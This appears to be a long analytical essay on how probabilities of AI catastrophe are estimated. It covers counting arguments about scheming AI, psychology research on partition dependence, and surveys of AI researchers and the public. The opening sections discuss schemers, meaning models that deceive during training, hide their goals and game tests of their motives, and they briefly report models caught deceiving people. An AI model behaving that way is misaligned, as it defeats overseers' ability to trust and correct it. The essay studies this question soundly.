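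In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that overfitting networks sit in smaller regions of similar behaviour than networks that generalise. Small differences in width become enormous differences in volume, because a region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume. But *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that individually small regions can still matter if there are enough of them.

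So a count of the right things can be informative. But nobody has measured what share of parameter settings would produce a schemer, and Hubinger acknowledges that low-level facts about parameters are hard to connect to something like deception.

### Simplicity may not favour good goals

If training favours simple functions, that explains why networks generalise, but it doesn't mean that training favours friendly goals. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it down, and a short piece of code can specify a terrible goal.

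Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that counting goals and comparing their simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. Bad goals such as "the goal is AARDVARK" and "the goal is ABACUS" make a much longer list than "the goal is HELPFULNESS". But a program that contains only "the goal is", and fills the blank with whatever happens to be in memory, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Because that short program produces a random goal, it describes the same possibility as the long list of bad goals.

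He also pointed out why the overfitting parallel may not apply to a very capable AI. A network that has only memorised its sums fails on the first new one, but a capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, because giving them serves that goal. Its training score therefore can't distinguish it from an honest model, and training will remove it, whether over 100 steps or a million, only if scheming puts it at some disadvantage.

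Training probably does disfavour schemers. Byrnes grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but thinks this evidence against doom might be infinitesimal. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer substantially more than a simpler goal helps it. Schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty and human values to do well, so a schemer gains little by leaving them out of its goal. Carlsmith's view is more reassuring than anything in the dispute about indifference, because it gives a reason why training would disfavour schemers, and developers could strengthen that effect by putting models under more time pressure.

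Zack Davis, reviewing Belrose and Pope's essay, asked what counting the possibilities adds once we weight them by simplicity. We can infer that our lottery ticket will lose because almost all tickets lose and each has the same chance of winning. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong.

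Another commenter replied that we can still count possibilities if we weight each one by its probability. That is true, but the weights can reverse the result. If there are a thousand bad goals and one good goal, and the good one is 10,000 times as likely as each bad one, the good goal has a probability of 10,000/11,000, or about 91%. The commenter was really claiming that every reasonable weighting puts most of the probability on goals unlike ours. Davis answered that the same reasoning seems to rule out image recognition and speech synthesis, which both work.

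### Greenland on the map

A forum post from May 2026 considered whether every reasonable weighting agrees. It argued that "the space of goals" is a projection, like a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa even though Africa is about fourteen times its size. A future AI will be enormously complicated, and people flatten it into a list of goals so that they can think about it. The share of the list that looks friendly may depend on how they flatten it, much as the answer to Bertrand's question depends on how someone draws the chord.

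A commenter objected that minds that value human happiness are rare under nearly every projection, and that making them common requires building a lot of specific information into the weighting. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", since it treats the possible projections as a fair sample. The commenter then asked whether the author would assign a 50% probability to a superintelligence that spends its time building anime catgirls. The author wouldn't, but thought it unlikely because of the culture inside AI companies and the economic pressures on them, not because of the size of any space of possibilities.

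In the paper's best example, hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would make an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs. Most would produce blobs of brain. If we knew only that, we would confidently expect intelligent animals to be legless, but evolution produces legs readily. We don't know how hard it is to design training that produces friendly AI as readily.

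The commenter was probably right that friendly goals are rare under most weightings that contain no information about people, but the risk depends on how easily training can supply that information. The commenter guessed that a superintelligent network with random parameters has a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly, that first learning from human data raises this to about 20%, and that further training raises it to perhaps 50%. The commenter admitted making up these numbers on the spot, but they illustrate the point. Odds of 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ to one correspond to about 33,000 bits, roughly the information in two pages of plain text, and companies train models on vastly more text than that. The rarity of friendly goals before training hardly matters if even a tiny part of this text determines the AI's goals, but it could still matter a great deal if the text determines only its knowledge.

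### Looking at trained models

Experiments can help answer that question. Davis cites one in which researchers trained an AI to play a video game with a coin always at the right-hand edge of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training rounds, the AI learned to get the coin, even though astronomically many other rules fitted those rounds equally well. Byrnes objects that scheming was far beyond this AI, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a more capable one would scheme.

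The models tested in 2025 and 2026 could come closer to scheming. Researchers caught some of them deceiving people, and a few reasoning about how their behaviour in training would shape later models. Both can be part of scheming, but a model may also deceive people because its training rewarded deception, without any plan to gain power. How much these cases should raise the estimated probability of scheming depends on how often models without such a plan would do the same. Researchers can investigate this by changing the training and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Carlsmith warns that a schemer would try to pass any test meant to reveal its motives, so good behaviour is weaker evidence against scheming when a model can tell that it is being tested.

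## Do people's probability judgments depend on how a question is divided?

Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates lean towards an equal share for each outcome, even when people know something about the subject. As a result, the estimates depend on which outcomes a question brings to mind, though few people estimate a probability by listing the outcomes and dividing it equally among them.

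### Will Sunday be the hottest day?

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability "that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" and others for the probability "that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday". Apart from ties, these are the same event. Fox and Rottenstreich argued that people who read the first question think of two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, while people who read the second think of seven, one for each day. If both groups lean towards equal shares, the first group's answers should lean towards 1/2 and the second group's towards 1/7.

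In their first study, 94 people answered three questions, either all in the yes-or-no wording or all in the which-one wording. Besides the Sunday question, they estimated the chance that the University of Illinois would win a women's lacrosse title and the chance that General Motors shares would rise more than any other stock in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies. With the which-one wording, 49% of the answers were 1/n, where n is the number of days, teams or companies, compared with 19% with the yes-or-no wording. Answers of 1/2 were more common with the yes-or-no wording (19%) than with the which-one wording (8%).

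To check whether the which-one wording simply makes people give lower numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people for the probability that the warmest day of the next week would be a weekday. Equal shares over the seven days give 5/7, or 71%, which is higher than 1/2. This time the which-one wording raised the average answer from 61% to 72% and the share of people who answered 5/7 from 23% to 55%. The medians hardly differed, at 69% and 71%.

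Another study gave 73 people some relevant evidence. They read that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and that a letter of recommendation described one applicant, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of the probability that K.T. would get an offer was 0.40 with the yes-or-no wording and 0.23 with a wording that brought the other applicants to mind. In the first group, 6% answered exactly 1/10, compared with 28% in the second.

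In the last study, 144 people made a choice instead of estimating a probability. Each could take $10 for certain or a bet that paid $50 if General Motors had the biggest rise in the index that day. Fox and Rottenstreich picked some participants at random and paid them according to their choices. The bet was chosen by 23% of those who read the yes-or-no wording and 11% of those who read the other wording. This difference is just statistically significant on a one-sided test, but would just miss significance on the usual two-sided test.

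The bet would be worth $25 on average if General Motors had a 1/2 chance, and $1.67 if it had a 1/30 chance. More than three-quarters of the people who read the yes-or-no wording still preferred the $10, so not many of them can have believed the chance was close to 1/2.

### A larger replication

These samples were small. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the four studies with 603 Americans recruited online. Reviewers had approved their plan before they collected the data. Every participant answered all the questions, half of them in the yes-or-no wording and half in the which-one wording. They replaced Illinois with Michigan and General Motors with IBM, because the originals had dropped out of the lacrosse league and the index. They also told participants that the league had seven teams, and paid everyone a fixed fee, so nobody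 could win the $50.

The last column of the table compares each effect size with the original. An effect size here is the gap between the two groups' averages relative to the spread of the answers. Ding and Feldman had to reconstruct most of the original effect sizes from published significance levels, so the percentages are rough.

| Event | Median, yes-or-no wording | Median, which-one wording | Equal shares, which-one wording | Effect as a share of the original |
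|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 23.75% | 15% | 14% | 45% |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 20% | 15% | 14% | 27% |
| IBM shares rise the most | 10% | 5% | 3% | 15% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% | 55% |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 70% | 50% | 10% | 85% |

Answers to the Sunday, weekday and job questions differed clearly between the wordings. The lacrosse question passed only one of the two main statistical tests, and the IBM question passed neither. In the yes-or-no group 21% chose the bet, compared with 24% in the which-one group, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

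Ding and Feldman compared eleven effect sizes with the originals. They classed one as consistent with the original, seven as smaller, and three as showing no effect. One of the seven, for the lacrosse question, has a confidence interval that includes zero, so by their own definition it should be classed as showing no effect.

Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful", while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The label depends on whether the first study counts as a success. Ding and Feldman had said in advance that three successes out of four would count as a successful replication, but not how they would score a study with three questions. After seeing the results, they decided that two questions out of three were enough, and they report this openly. Without the first study, they would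 have had two successes, which is a mixed result under their rule.

Both failures involved share prices, and Ding and Feldman suggest that people may approach financial questions differently. One reviewer, whose comments appear with Espinosa (2025), *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, suggested that the betting result might reflect a difference between choosing and stating a probability. That can't fully explain the failures, because the IBM question asked for a probability and also failed. Answering earlier questions might also have weakened the effect. People who saw the IBM question first gave average answers of 22% under one wording and 14% under the other, while those who had already answered other questions gave nearly the same average under both. But the first group was small, only one of two tests reached the strict threshold Ding and Feldman had set,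 and they concluded that any effect of order was probably very small.

People in the replication also rarely answered 50%. Of those who read the yes-or-no question about Sunday, 19% answered within five percentage points of 1/2 and 34% within five points of 1/7, so about a third had apparently thought of the seven days without prompting. Most people therefore don't infer a chance of one half from the fact that Sunday either will or won't be the hottest day. They may be more likely to reason this way about AI, where no list of alternatives is as familiar as the days of the week.

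Checking that one's probabilities add up to 100% wouldn't catch this bias. Ding and Feldman also asked everyone for the probability that each event would *not* happen. The average probabilities that an event would and would not happen added up to about 100% in nine of the ten combinations of question and wording. Each group's average answers were therefore roughly consistent, even though they were inconsistent with the other group's.

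### Starting from equal shares and adjusting too little

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know about the events.

A weighted average expresses this idea. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model of this kind. For an event that makes up one of n cells,

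stated probability = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × e

Here e is the probability that the person's evidence alone would support, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal shares. If w is 0, the partition makes no difference. If w is 1, the person ignores the evidence and states the ignorance prior.

Suppose someone's evidence about AI supports a 5% chance of catastrophe, and w is 0.3. If the question is whether there will be a catastrophe, n is 2, and the answer is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 18.5%. If the question lists ten possible futures, one of them a catastrophe, the answer is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 6.5%. The first answer is almost three times the second, even though the evidence is the same.

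The distortion matters most for unlikely events. In the yes-or-no version, 15 of the 18.5 percentage points come from equal shares. If the evidence had supported 45%, the two answers would have been 46.5% and 34.5%. The gap would still have been 12 points, but the first answer would have been only about a third higher than the second.

The formula also works backwards. In the original job study, equal shares were 1/2 for one group and 1/10 for the other, and the medians were 0.40 and 0.23. If both groups had the same w and e, then

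0.40 = 0.5w + (1 − w)e

0.23 = 0.1w + (1 − w)e

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.17 = 0.4w, so w is about 0.43. Substituting this into either line gives e as about 33%. On this reading, the letter made K.T.'s chances look about three times as good as the average applicant's, and the two wordings moved the answers away from 33% in opposite directions.

The weight varies between questions. The same calculation on the average answers in Ding and Feldman's replication gives a w of 0.31 for the job question, 0.47 for the weekday question, 0.15 for the Sunday question and 0.04 for the IBM question. Some of these are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that everyone thought of the cells their wording suggested, and many of the people who read the yes-or-no question about Sunday evidently didn't. Nobody could use these numbers to predict w for a question about AI.

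Fox and Clemen connect their findings with older research on *fault trees*, diagrams that list the ways a system can fail. If someone moves several listed causes into "other", people tend to give "other" too little extra probability. Psychologists had offered three explanations: listed causes come to mind more easily, a vague category such as "other" is open to interpretation, and participants may treat the list as a hint about the answer the experimenter expects. Fox and Clemen found that these explanations can't fully account for partition dependence, though they may account for some of it, especially in a real survey, where the person who wrote the list may well know something the respondent doesn't.

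### Does expertise help?

Two of Fox and Clemen's five studies found that the bias shrinks (w in the formula falls) as people know more about the subject of the question. But skill with probability evidently doesn't remove the bias, since their last study found it in top experts in decision analysis, whose profession includes helping other people state probabilities.

An engineer who has studied how training shapes a model's behaviour should therefore be less sensitive to the wording of a question about that behaviour. But a question about catastrophe also involves how governments would react to an accident, which the same engineer may know little about.

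Fox and Clemen addressed their results to analysts who collect probabilities from experts. These analysts usually supply the list of events, with considerable freedom over what goes in it, and whichever list they choose pulls the answers towards equal shares. An analyst who uses only one list can't tell how much it affected the answers. Asking the question with two different lists reveals the effect, and if the weighted average is roughly right, the calculation for K.T. shows how to estimate the expert's underlying judgment.

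Clemen and Ulu based another correction on a property of their model that they call interior additivity, and reported preliminary evidence that it reduces the bias. A correction is possible partly because the equal share is the same for any two yes-or-no questions, so it cancels when we subtract one answer from the other. Suppose the evidence supports a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and an 8% chance by 2100, and w is again 0.3. The stated answers are 17.1% and 20.6%, both far too high, but they differ by 3.5 points, which is much closer to the 5-point difference the evidence supports.

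In online surveys, experts' answers may also lean towards the numbers they gave to earlier questions. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, built a model that corrects for both this bias and the effect of the partition. Smithson and Segale found in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* that the partition also shifts people's answers when they give a range instead of a single number.

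### When "50%" means "I don't know"

Someone who writes "50" in a survey may not be stating a probability. In several surveys from the 1990s, researchers asked people to estimate the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and suspiciously many answered exactly 50%.

In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) traced this to the form of the question. The extra 50s appeared when people had to supply a number themselves, and vanished when they could choose from a scale with the possible answers marked on it. People who really believed in a 50% chance could still have chosen 50% on the scale. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people write "50" as short for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (Bruine de Bruin et al., 2000) examines what makes the excess of 50s larger or smaller.

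A more direct way to separate the two meanings is to ask people which one they intend. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. People who answered 50% were more likely to say they didn't know than people who gave other numbers. The estimates marked "don't know" were also less closely related to age, illness and visits to specialists, all of which bear on a person's real chance of dying. These estimates therefore contained less information about the risk, as one would expect if people really didn't know.

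When an event is unlikely, people who answer "50" because they have no idea can badly distort the average. If 80 people out of 100 say 5% and the other 20 write "50" for this reason, the mean is 14%, although nobody has a considered estimate above 5%. The median is still 5%. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, worked on a statistical remedy that redistributes the excess 50s among the other answers.

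Someone who arrives at 50% by applying the principle of indifference has a credence of one half and should regard a bet at even odds as fair, whereas someone who writes "50" for "no idea" may have no opinion about the bet. The commenter who put the base rate for doom "around .5" let that figure dominate an overall estimate, and so evidently meant it as a probability. Mostaque's "coin toss" is harder to classify. If he only meant that he had no idea, it would be a mistake to average it with other people's estimates.

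### Which group was right?

The two groups in the Sunday experiment had the same information and gave different probabilities to the same event, so at least one group's typical answer was wrong. We can't tell which from the answers alone. We think the which-one group did better because we know that, on average, the weather differs little between days of the week. Each day therefore has about a one in seven chance of being the hottest, whatever the participants answered, and anyone who doubts this can check old temperature records.

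The job question works the same way. One in ten is a sensible starting point because the company planned to hire 10 applicants out of 100. How far the letter should raise it depends on how often applicants with such letters get offers. Ding and Feldman suggest that the which-one answers may have been more common overall because they fit standard probability theory better. But that theory alone doesn't favour 1/7 over 1/2 for Sunday.

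For AI catastrophe, we have neither temperature records nor a known number of vacancies. Even if an experiment showed that people give higher estimates when the question has two possible answers than when it has ten, we still wouldn't know which estimates were closer to the truth. Averaging them wouldn't help either. The average of 1/2 and 1/7 is 32%, which is a poor estimate for Sunday.

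## Do surveys about AI catastrophe show the same effect?

Survey wording can change estimates of AI catastrophe far more than it changed estimates of Sunday's weather, but the largest known change had little to do with how the question divided the outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the Institute asked the same people again in a different format, the median was 1 in 15 million.

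### Percentages and "1 in X"

In the first version, people gave a percentage. In the second, they first read ten examples of events with known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". For extinction caused by AI, the median answer fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

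This isn't partition dependence, because both versions ask whether extinction will happen or not, so an equal share is 1/2 in each. Nor can the second answer be explained by people starting from equal shares and adjusting too little. In the weighted average from the previous section, the answer to a yes-or-no question can't be lower than w/2, so an answer of 1 in 30 million requires a w of at most 1 in 15 million, which means practically no pull towards one half.

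The answer format may have affected the results. People answering in percentages may think only of whole numbers, which makes 1% look tiny, while "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind. The examples may also have acted as anchors, shifting people's answers towards the chances listed. Both medians were just below the 1 in 10 million chance given for a newborn becoming president. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the Institute removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest chance left on the list. These people may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely.

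The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested testing them separately. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, and another would answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

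It is also unclear which answer is closer to what people believe. Karger thinks most people have little feel for chances such as one in a million, and that examples may help. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer is around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she knew something about how stings compare with lightning, but comparing lightning with AI is much harder.

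Percentages can mislead too. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI on a *New York Times* podcast while putting the chance of extinction at about 15%.

### What the tournament forecasters said

The Institute ran the public survey alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, wrote up their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates they rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither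 group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

Rose Hadshar and the Institute published the AI results. Extinction here means that AI kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives each group's median, with the public's answers for comparison.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
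| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Public, percentages | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | not reported | not reported | 1 in 30 million |

The experts' median for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but estimates varied much more within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some superforecasters answered exactly zero. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Differences in wording can't explain this spread, because members of each group answered the same question.

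The superforecasters' answers also show that people can give tiny numbers when asked for percentages. Their median was one in a million for 2030 but 0.38% for 2100, which is more than 100,000 times the public's second answer of 1 in 30 million. That is some evidence against treating 1 in 30 million as what people would say if they understood small probabilities. The evidence would be stronger if the Institute had also tried the second format on superforecasters and experts, which it had not done by September 2024.

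A smaller change in wording may have affected the tournament forecasters. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence by 2070. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Hadshar treats the new figures as estimates of extinction caused by AI, but the question didn't specify a cause. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts across all fields. The forecasters may have raised their estimates because they assumed advanced AI, or because they were now counting nuclear war and pandemics as well.

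### Five outcomes or two

A survey of AI researchers comes closer to testing partition dependence. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts contacted everyone it could reach who had published in at least one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

For one question, the researchers had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each person answered one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. One was about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another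 added "within the next 100 years", and the third was about human inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

| Question | Equal share | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes, one of them extremely bad | 20% | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 50% | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 50% | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 50% | 10% | 19.4% |

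If researchers had leaned strongly towards giving each outcome an equal probability, the direct questions should have produced much higher answers than the five-outcome question. But two of the three direct questions had the same median as the five-outcome question, 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Katja Grace, who leads it, calls the finding of at least 5% robust across the questions.

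The means look more like partition dependence. The mean answer to the first direct question is 16.2%, compared with 9.0% for the question with five outcomes. If the weighted average from the previous section explains the whole gap, w is 7.2/30, or 0.24, and the researchers' evidence alone would support an average of about 5.5%.

"Extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and presumably others. The five-outcome question also assumes that machines surpass people, which should make a catastrophe more likely. A consistent person would therefore normally give an extremely bad outcome at least as high a probability as extinction or disempowerment, but the average probability respondents gave it was only a little over half as high.

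A minority of high answers may explain why the means differ while the medians agree. Only about one researcher in ten gave the extremely bad outcome 25% or more, but at least a quarter of the answers to the question about losing control of AI were 29% or higher. Some of these higher answers may be 50s from people who had no idea. Someone with no idea who faces five outcomes is more likely to write 20 for each. Counting the answers of exactly 50% and exactly 20% would be a simple way to check this explanation.

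The 2022 wave of the survey weakens this interpretation. The equal shares were the same as in 2023, but the mean was 14% for the five-outcome question and 15.7% for the first direct one. The same calculation gives a w of only 0.06. Just 149 people answered the direct question in 2022, so chance could have hidden part of a larger gap, but the effect is not consistent across the two years.

The 2023 comparison could also hide partition dependence because the same people answered both kinds of question. Anyone who had given 5% to the extremely bad outcome might have repeated that number later to be consistent, so the equal medians can't show that the partition made no difference. The difference in means isn't proof of partition dependence either, because the questions also differed in their events and assumptions.

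Even the answers to the direct questions are inconsistent with each other. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused it, so the question about losing control describes a narrower event. Yet its median answer was higher, at 10% compared with 5%, in both 2022 and 2023. Both are yes-or-no questions, so dividing probability equally between the possible answers can't explain the difference. Naming a specific way for AI to cause extinction may have made extinction easier to imagine. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves.

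Answers to the five-outcome question also depend on more than the number of outcomes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% in a 2016 survey and 2% in a 2019 one. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results when its FAQ appeared.

### How firmly do researchers hold their numbers?

Elsewhere in the 2023 survey, wording affected AI researchers' answers even on subjects close to their work. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely machines were to surpass people at every task within a fixed number of years, and asked others how many years it would take for this to reach a fixed probability. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from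 2047 to 2116. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. But the people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further away.

Since researchers' forecasts can move by decades in this way, their 5% for extinction might also depend on the format. Perhaps, like the public, some of them write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several arguments against this. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why they would write 5. If 5% meant less than 1%, it would also be unclear what the many answers of 10% and 50% meant. And researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of superhuman AI give numbers similar to, or somewhat higher than,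 those of researchers who haven't.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the public's median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million in the second format. Either people sometimes write 5% for a chance they consider minute, or the second format changed what they thought. The argument about researchers who have thought more about AI risk is better. Someone who thinks about it for years will probably come across other small probabilities, and if these had the same effect as the Institute's examples, the most thoughtful researchers should give much lower numbers. They don't, but that may be because people who find the risk high are more likely to choose to think about it.

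### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Surveys can also divide the range of possible answers in different ways. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll that asked about 570 members of the American public how likely very advanced AI would be to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. People typed a number, moved a slider or pressed one of several buttons marked with ranges.

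People gave substantially lower answers with the buttons. Nathan Young, who helped run the poll, suggested that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. Probabilities below 5% take up a twentieth of a slider's length, but here they had two buttons. People who spread their answers evenly over the buttons would therefore choose low probabilities more often than people who spread them evenly along the slider. This resembles the choice between a uniform prior on a probability and one on its logarithm, although the poll divided up the answers rather than the possible futures.

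AI Impacts also showed people arguments about AI risk and then asked for their estimates again. In the main round, the arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling. The poll's organisers did no careful error checking, so its details deserve little weight, but the music argument's high rating needs explaining if these answers are settled beliefs.

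Across all the formats, the median was 11% and the mean 24%. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its own earlier survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, though the most common single answer was about 1%. The public's median has been 2% in the Institute's survey and 11% and about 15% in the other two. Format can't explain the whole difference, because the samples differed and the questions that produced the 11% included disempowerment, set no deadline and were conditional on people building very advanced AI.

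### A range called "roughly a coin flip"

Ranges that favour the middle could have the opposite effect from the low-probability buttons. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience answered a survey before and after. Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) adapted the first direct question from the 2023 survey, but asked people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They offered seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and labelled the middle one, 40–60%, "roughly a coin flip".

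Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer before the talk was in that middle range. About 57% of the audience put the risk at 40% or higher, so as few as seven people in the middle range would have been enough to place the median there. After the talk, the median moved to 60–80%, and 65% put the risk at 40% or higher, so at most 13 people, or 15%, could have been in the middle range. An equal split over the seven ranges would have put about the same share there. The published totals therefore rule out a large cluster around 50% after the talk, but they don't show whether there was one before it.

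Written descriptions might affect such clusters. Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that people interpreting probabilities in expert reports gave fewer excess fifty-fifty answers when the reports used numbers, with or without words, than when they used words alone. The Harvard ranges had both numbers and words, but the Harvard audience was stating its own probabilities rather than interpreting someone else's.

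The Harvard median is about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The ranges may have contributed, since three of the seven lie entirely above 60% and only one lies below 5%. That one covers both 4% and 1 in 30 million, which differ by a factor of more than a million and which the Institute's second format would have separated. But the audience chose to attend a talk about a book with that title, more than two years of AI progress had passed, and the question told people to assume nobody would restrain the companies. Any of these could matter more than the ranges.

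### Three scenarios for 2030

In November 2025 a forum post criticised a question whose list of possibilities may have shaped the answers more directly. The question was about the speed of AI progress, not catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute had given its panel of AI experts and forecasters three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. No scenario had less progress than the slow one, in which AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.

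The critic thought that the slow scenario was already close to human-level AI, and that the list therefore made fast progress look normal. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality *best*, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose the slow one. The author also said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which suggests the critic's description of it as extremely aggressive was at least debatable.

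The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Equal shares would be 33% each, so the experts didn't just divide 100 by three. They may still have leaned towards equal shares, or favoured moderate because it was the middle option. Adding a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves, would lower each equal share to 25%. The Institute would need to show the longer list to a separate group to find out whether the experts' answers also fell.

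The critic found another problem in how the Institute reported the results. The question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the Institute presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 51% sure of it would both answer 30%. The author at first defended the presentation but agreed to add the words "best matching". In December 2025 the Institute changed its report, which now describes the answers as predictions of the panel's votes. The author also said that the panel's surveys include tests of how wording and format affect the answers, and that the results would follow.

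### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these surveys randomly assigned experts to different partitions of the same AI catastrophe question. AI Impacts could do this with little change to its survey, which already assigns wordings at random. One group would give the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years as a yes-or-no question. A second group would divide 100% among five outcomes, exactly one of which is that event, and a third would divide it among ten, again with exactly one being that event. Each person would answer only one version, and all versions would use the same definition, deadline, assumptions about future AI and way of entering a number.

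If w is 0.24 and the evidence supports 5.5%, the average answers should be about 16% for the yes-or-no question, 9% for five outcomes and 6.6% for ten. A fourth group could get a different list of five outcomes, with three kinds of catastrophe and two kinds of survival. Its probabilities for the three catastrophes should add up to about 18.6%, about twice the average for the other list of five. If w is close to zero, all four groups should give about the same answer. If answers vary as much as they did in 2023, a survey with about 170 researchers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gap between two groups. Four groups of that size would need about 680 researchers, and AI Impacts had 2,778.

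## Can any rule pick out the right starting probability?

Surveys can show that estimates of AI catastrophe depend on wording, but not where someone with no evidence should start. The principle of indifference doesn't settle this either, because someone must first choose a partition, or a quantity to treat as uniform. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed several rules for making that choice. These rules solve many problems about straws, dice and experiments, but getting a single answer about AI from them would require information that nobody has.

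### Changes that shouldn't matter

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question about the random chord had one right answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. The question doesn't mention the circle's exact size or position, so Jaynes argued that its answer, if it has one, must stay the same when the circle grows or moves slightly.

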